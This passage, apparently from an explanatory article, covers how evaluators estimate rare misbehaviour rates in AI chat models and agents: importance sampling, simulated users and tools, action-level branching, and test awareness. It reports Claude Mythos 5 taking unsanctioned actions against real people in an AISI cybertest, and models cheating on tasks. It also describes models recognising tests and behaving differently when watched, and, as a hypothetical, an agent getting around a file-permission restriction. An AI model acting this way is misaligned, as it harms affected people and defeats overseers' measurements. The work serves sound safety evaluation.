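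Evaluators can therefore predict the next model's behaviour fairly well from recent real prompts, at least when people's use of the product changes gradually. Predictions from older public prompts are less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, which WildChat's short conversations seldom resemble.

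Even a simulation that uses real prompts can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to produce failures and correcting for the resulting bias, which would apply importance sampling to prompts as well as answers.

### Conversations

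In a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, so the evaluator has to simulate the user. Angell and colleagues show how importance sampling would work:

weight = product, over all the model's messages, of (probability under the target ÷ probability under the proposal)

The same program writes the simulated user's messages whichever model is replying, so their probabilities cancel out of the formula. For a reasoning model, the ratios again include the reasoning tokens, even if the judge reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues did not test the method on conversations. Long conversations would make the weights unstable, as long answers do, and the resulting rate would apply only to users who behave like the simulated one.

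### Agents

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. The result of each action affects the next, and a single task can involve hundreds of actions. If each of 300 actions had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, about 0.3% of runs would include a harmful action. Yang, Mittal and colleagues argue that such rare events can become the main safety concern as agents work longer without supervision.

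The evaluator must also simulate the tools, because an untested agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to measure. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in which any tool that could change something returned an invented result in the correct format. A batch of 100 runs took less than ten minutes, but the test did not cover how the real systems behave or any lasting changes to them.

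Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic simulation on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A language model simulated the tools' results, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model then tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own tasks also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones.

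An evaluator can build a tree of an agent's possible behaviour at three levels of detail:

| Each branch is | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The start of a reply or command | The tree grows too fast to cover a whole run |
| A message | Conversations | Each branch needs its own simulated user |
| An action | Agents | The files and tools must be in the same state at the start of each branch |

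Branching by action combines all the wordings and reasoning that lead to the same command. Suppose 2% of runs reach a point where the agent lacks permission to open a file. The evaluator saves the state of several such runs, continues them 200 times in total, and finds that the agent gets around the restriction in six of the continuations. The agent therefore gets around this restriction in about 2% × 3%, or 0.06%, of all runs.

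The best place to branch may be well before the visible failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs back to the original fault in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and found that it typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. These were failures to complete a task, so harmful actions may follow a different pattern.

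Agent tests often have few runs, which leaves a wide margin of error. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exact 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36%. An agent's failure rate may also depend on the wording of the test's standing instructions, which METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, believes can influence how often a model cheats.

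### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The share for simulated deployments was much closer to the share for real use.

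Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly underestimate how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured failure rate is distorted only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 answers when it doesn't suspect a test and once in 10,000 when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of test answers and 5% of real ones, the measured rate will be about 1.1 in 10,000 and the real rate about 9.6 in 10,000. With more test answers, the estimate would be more precise but no closer to the real rate. Importance sampling has the same limitation, because its weights correct for sampling from an altered model, not for using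 an artificial prompt.

The evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the result as tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

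*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a difference in the other direction, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured strongly changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at the purpose of the test.

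Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model more dangerous. After the AISI incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid justification, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour, and the paper advises evaluators to treat such actions as important evidence of a failure.

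Test awareness can raise or lower measured failure rates, so an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that the real rates are higher. Developers don't always publish enough information to correct for it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

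*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out whether the tasks or the test environment make the model suspect a test. AISI takes coding tasks from its staff's real use of an agent and runs them in the test environment. If the tasks cause the suspicion, they should also cause it in real use, and the measured rate can still be representative. If the environment causes it, the evaluator needs to make the environment more realistic before applying the rate to real use.
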